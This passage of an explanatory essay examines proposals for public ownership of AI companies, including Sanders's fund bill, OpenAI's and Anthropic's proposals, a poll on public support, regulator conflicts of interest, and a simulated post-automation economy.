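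Others on the right disagreed. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

In April, OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund in a policy paper. The fund could pay its returns directly to citizens, including those with no money to invest. In the version Fortune (2026) describes, companies would donate the shares, so taxpayers would not have to buy them, but the government would probably need permission from Congress to hold them. According to Angelo (2026), OpenAI's paper also suggested shifting taxes from labour to capital, including higher taxes on company income.

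By early July, OpenAI was considering giving the government 5 per cent of the company, though Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the discussions as very preliminary. Other large AI developers were meant to contribute too, but Tom's Hardware noted that none had indicated they would.

A gift of 5 per cent of OpenAI would do little for anyone without a wage. Fortune put the company's value at more than $850 billion, so the stake would be worth at least $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. A fund that paid out 5 per cent of its value each year would give each person about $6. If OpenAI became a hundred times as valuable, each person would get about $600 a year. The government also could not block any company decision with only 5 per cent of the votes.

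In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic makes different proposals for unemployment of about 5 per cent, about 10 per cent and an unprecedented level. At 5 per cent, it would make government-backed investment accounts available to more people and let the accounts hold stakes in AI companies. Existing accounts can hold only index funds. The Decoder reports that everyone would get an account at birth. At 10 per cent, Anthropic would concentrate on unemployment insurance. It considers basic income, sovereign wealth funds and other ways of sharing company ownership only for unprecedented unemployment, and admits that it is less sure of the answers there.

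Starting the accounts before a crisis makes sense, because people gain most from shares they own before prices rise. But the amounts would have to be much larger. A law passed in 2025 gives $1,000 to every American baby born between 2025 and 2028. At a return of 5 per cent after inflation, this would grow to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday and could then provide about $120 a year.

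Unemployment could also be a poor trigger. People who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed, and wages could fall a long way while most people still had jobs. Anthropic says governments should watch labour's share of income as well.

The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts more weight on payments. He wrote in June that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments might need a basic income funded by a tax on AI companies or a higher tax on capital gains (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*, 2026). This would share the income from AI without changing who controls the companies.

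Companies that offer the public a stake may do so for their own benefit. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A government that owned part of a company would find it harder to let it fail. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for them with other money.

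### What did the 69 per cent support?

Many Americans seem to support a compulsory transfer. *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults that the polling company Verasight ran from 18 to 29 June. In it, 69 per cent supported legislation that would require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Support was 82 per cent among Democrats, 77 per cent among independents and 59 per cent among Republicans.

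Verasight randomly gave some people a different version of the question, which Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* quotes in full. It first named Sanders as the senator who had proposed the legislation, then asked, "Do you support or oppose this proposal?" With this wording, support was 64 per cent overall and 48 per cent among Republicans.

A clear majority said yes, and the five-point difference between the two versions may be chance. Verasight gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for the whole sample, but if half of the sample saw each version, the margin for the difference is about 5.6 points.

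The survey's wording probably raised support. The named version described "a fund owned by the American public", which sounds more attractive than a fund run by seven presidential nominees. It did not mention that pension funds would lose half of their stake in these companies, or that Google would have to break itself up. The survey is good evidence that Americans do not find public ownership of AI shocking, but much weaker evidence that they would support this bill after a long campaign against it.

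### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owned part of an AI company would profit from some of the things it is supposed to prevent. Axios points out that officials with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to restrict one of its models. This conflict is a realistic possibility, since Tom's Hardware reports that the 5 per cent offer surfaced days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

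The conflict also affects prices. Four competing firms charged 21.6 for the good that cost 2 to make, and a monopolist charged 51. A public fund that owned half of each firm would earn about 768 at the lower price and 1,200 at the higher one. But customers, who are also members of the public, would lose about 1,870 at the higher price, more than four times what the fund would gain. Sanders's bill forbids the commissioners to coordinate competing companies, but they could still see that a price war would reduce next year's payments.

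Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) similarly objects that public ownership would tie the public interest to the profits and share prices of AI companies. Norway largely avoids this problem by investing abroad. Meade's plan would reduce it by spreading the state's money over the whole economy and leaving private managers in charge, but the state would then have less power to overrule those managers. A government cannot have all the benefits of a controlling stake and still be as impartial as one that owns no shares.

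Political control could be a greater danger than greed. A president who could influence half the votes at every large AI company might use that influence to punish critics or reward friends. Sanders's commissioners would serve for five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. But in 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several American commissions with similar protection, so the bill would not guarantee that the power it took from a few founders went to the public.

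Some economists oppose an American fund for more ordinary reasons. Sovereign wealth funds usually invest surplus state revenue (Schena, 2026), and the United States has a large deficit. In the Kent Clark Center's survey of economists, *Sovereign Wealth Funds*, John Campbell of Harvard answered that private markets have plenty of capital and that the best use of government revenue is to pay off debt. That is a good argument against borrowing to buy shares, but it is less persuasive when the state gets the shares for nothing. Paying off debt also would not give anyone a claim on the machines.

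People in other countries would get nothing from an American fund, even if their work and data had helped make the companies valuable. They might also trust the companies less. Quartz compares this with American suspicion of Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and expects allies to ask whether a company partly owned by Washington could act independently. A foreign hospital that depended on an American model might reasonably worry about being cut off in a trade dispute.

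### A simulated economy

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares policies in a computer model of an economy that is gradually automating. Simulated households earn wages, save and buy shares, and some consistently get better returns than others. The state can tax them, pay a basic income and own shares, and foreigners can own part of the capital. The model tracks every payment, so money one party spends always reaches another.

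With no redistribution, the Gini coefficient for wealth settled at about 0.63. A wealth tax lowered it to about 0.15, even though some of the rich hid their money or moved it abroad. An income tax that funded a basic income left the coefficient close to where it started. Presumably people spent most of their basic income, so they had more to live on but did not own much more of the capital. This supports Trammell and Ho's distinction between sharing income and sharing control.

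Shared ownership alone did not keep the government solvent. Governments that taxed enough could pay their bills and even use their surpluses to build up a fund of shares. When a welfare state promised a basic income without enough tax revenue, its debt grew faster than the economy.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. Wealth in the model is much less concentrated than in the United States, where the coefficient is around 0.8, so a fall to 0.15 there is probably unrealistic. Wossnig values shares at the cost of the capital behind them, which leaves out the booms and crashes that would affect a fund of AI shares. In the model, wage earners who save and buy shares also keep wealth from concentrating without limit, but full automation would leave no wage earners. The model also leaves out politicians, who might end the sharing.

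Wossnig's main result concerns countries that import their AI. British companies, for example, might pay an American developer to use its AI. In Wossnig's model, these fees equal about an eighth of output, and the foreign owners use them to buy more of the country's capital until they own about 70 per cent of it. If the fees rise as automation spreads, foreigners end up with nearly all the capital.

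A British wealth tax would not reach these owners because they do not live in Britain. A tax on robots or company profits would not collect much either, since most of the money leaves the country as a business expense. Wossnig finds that the tax has to fall on the AI company's sales in Britain or on the fees as they cross the border. A government could use that revenue to buy shares abroad, as Norway did with its oil money, but it would have to start while its own citizens still owned most of the country.
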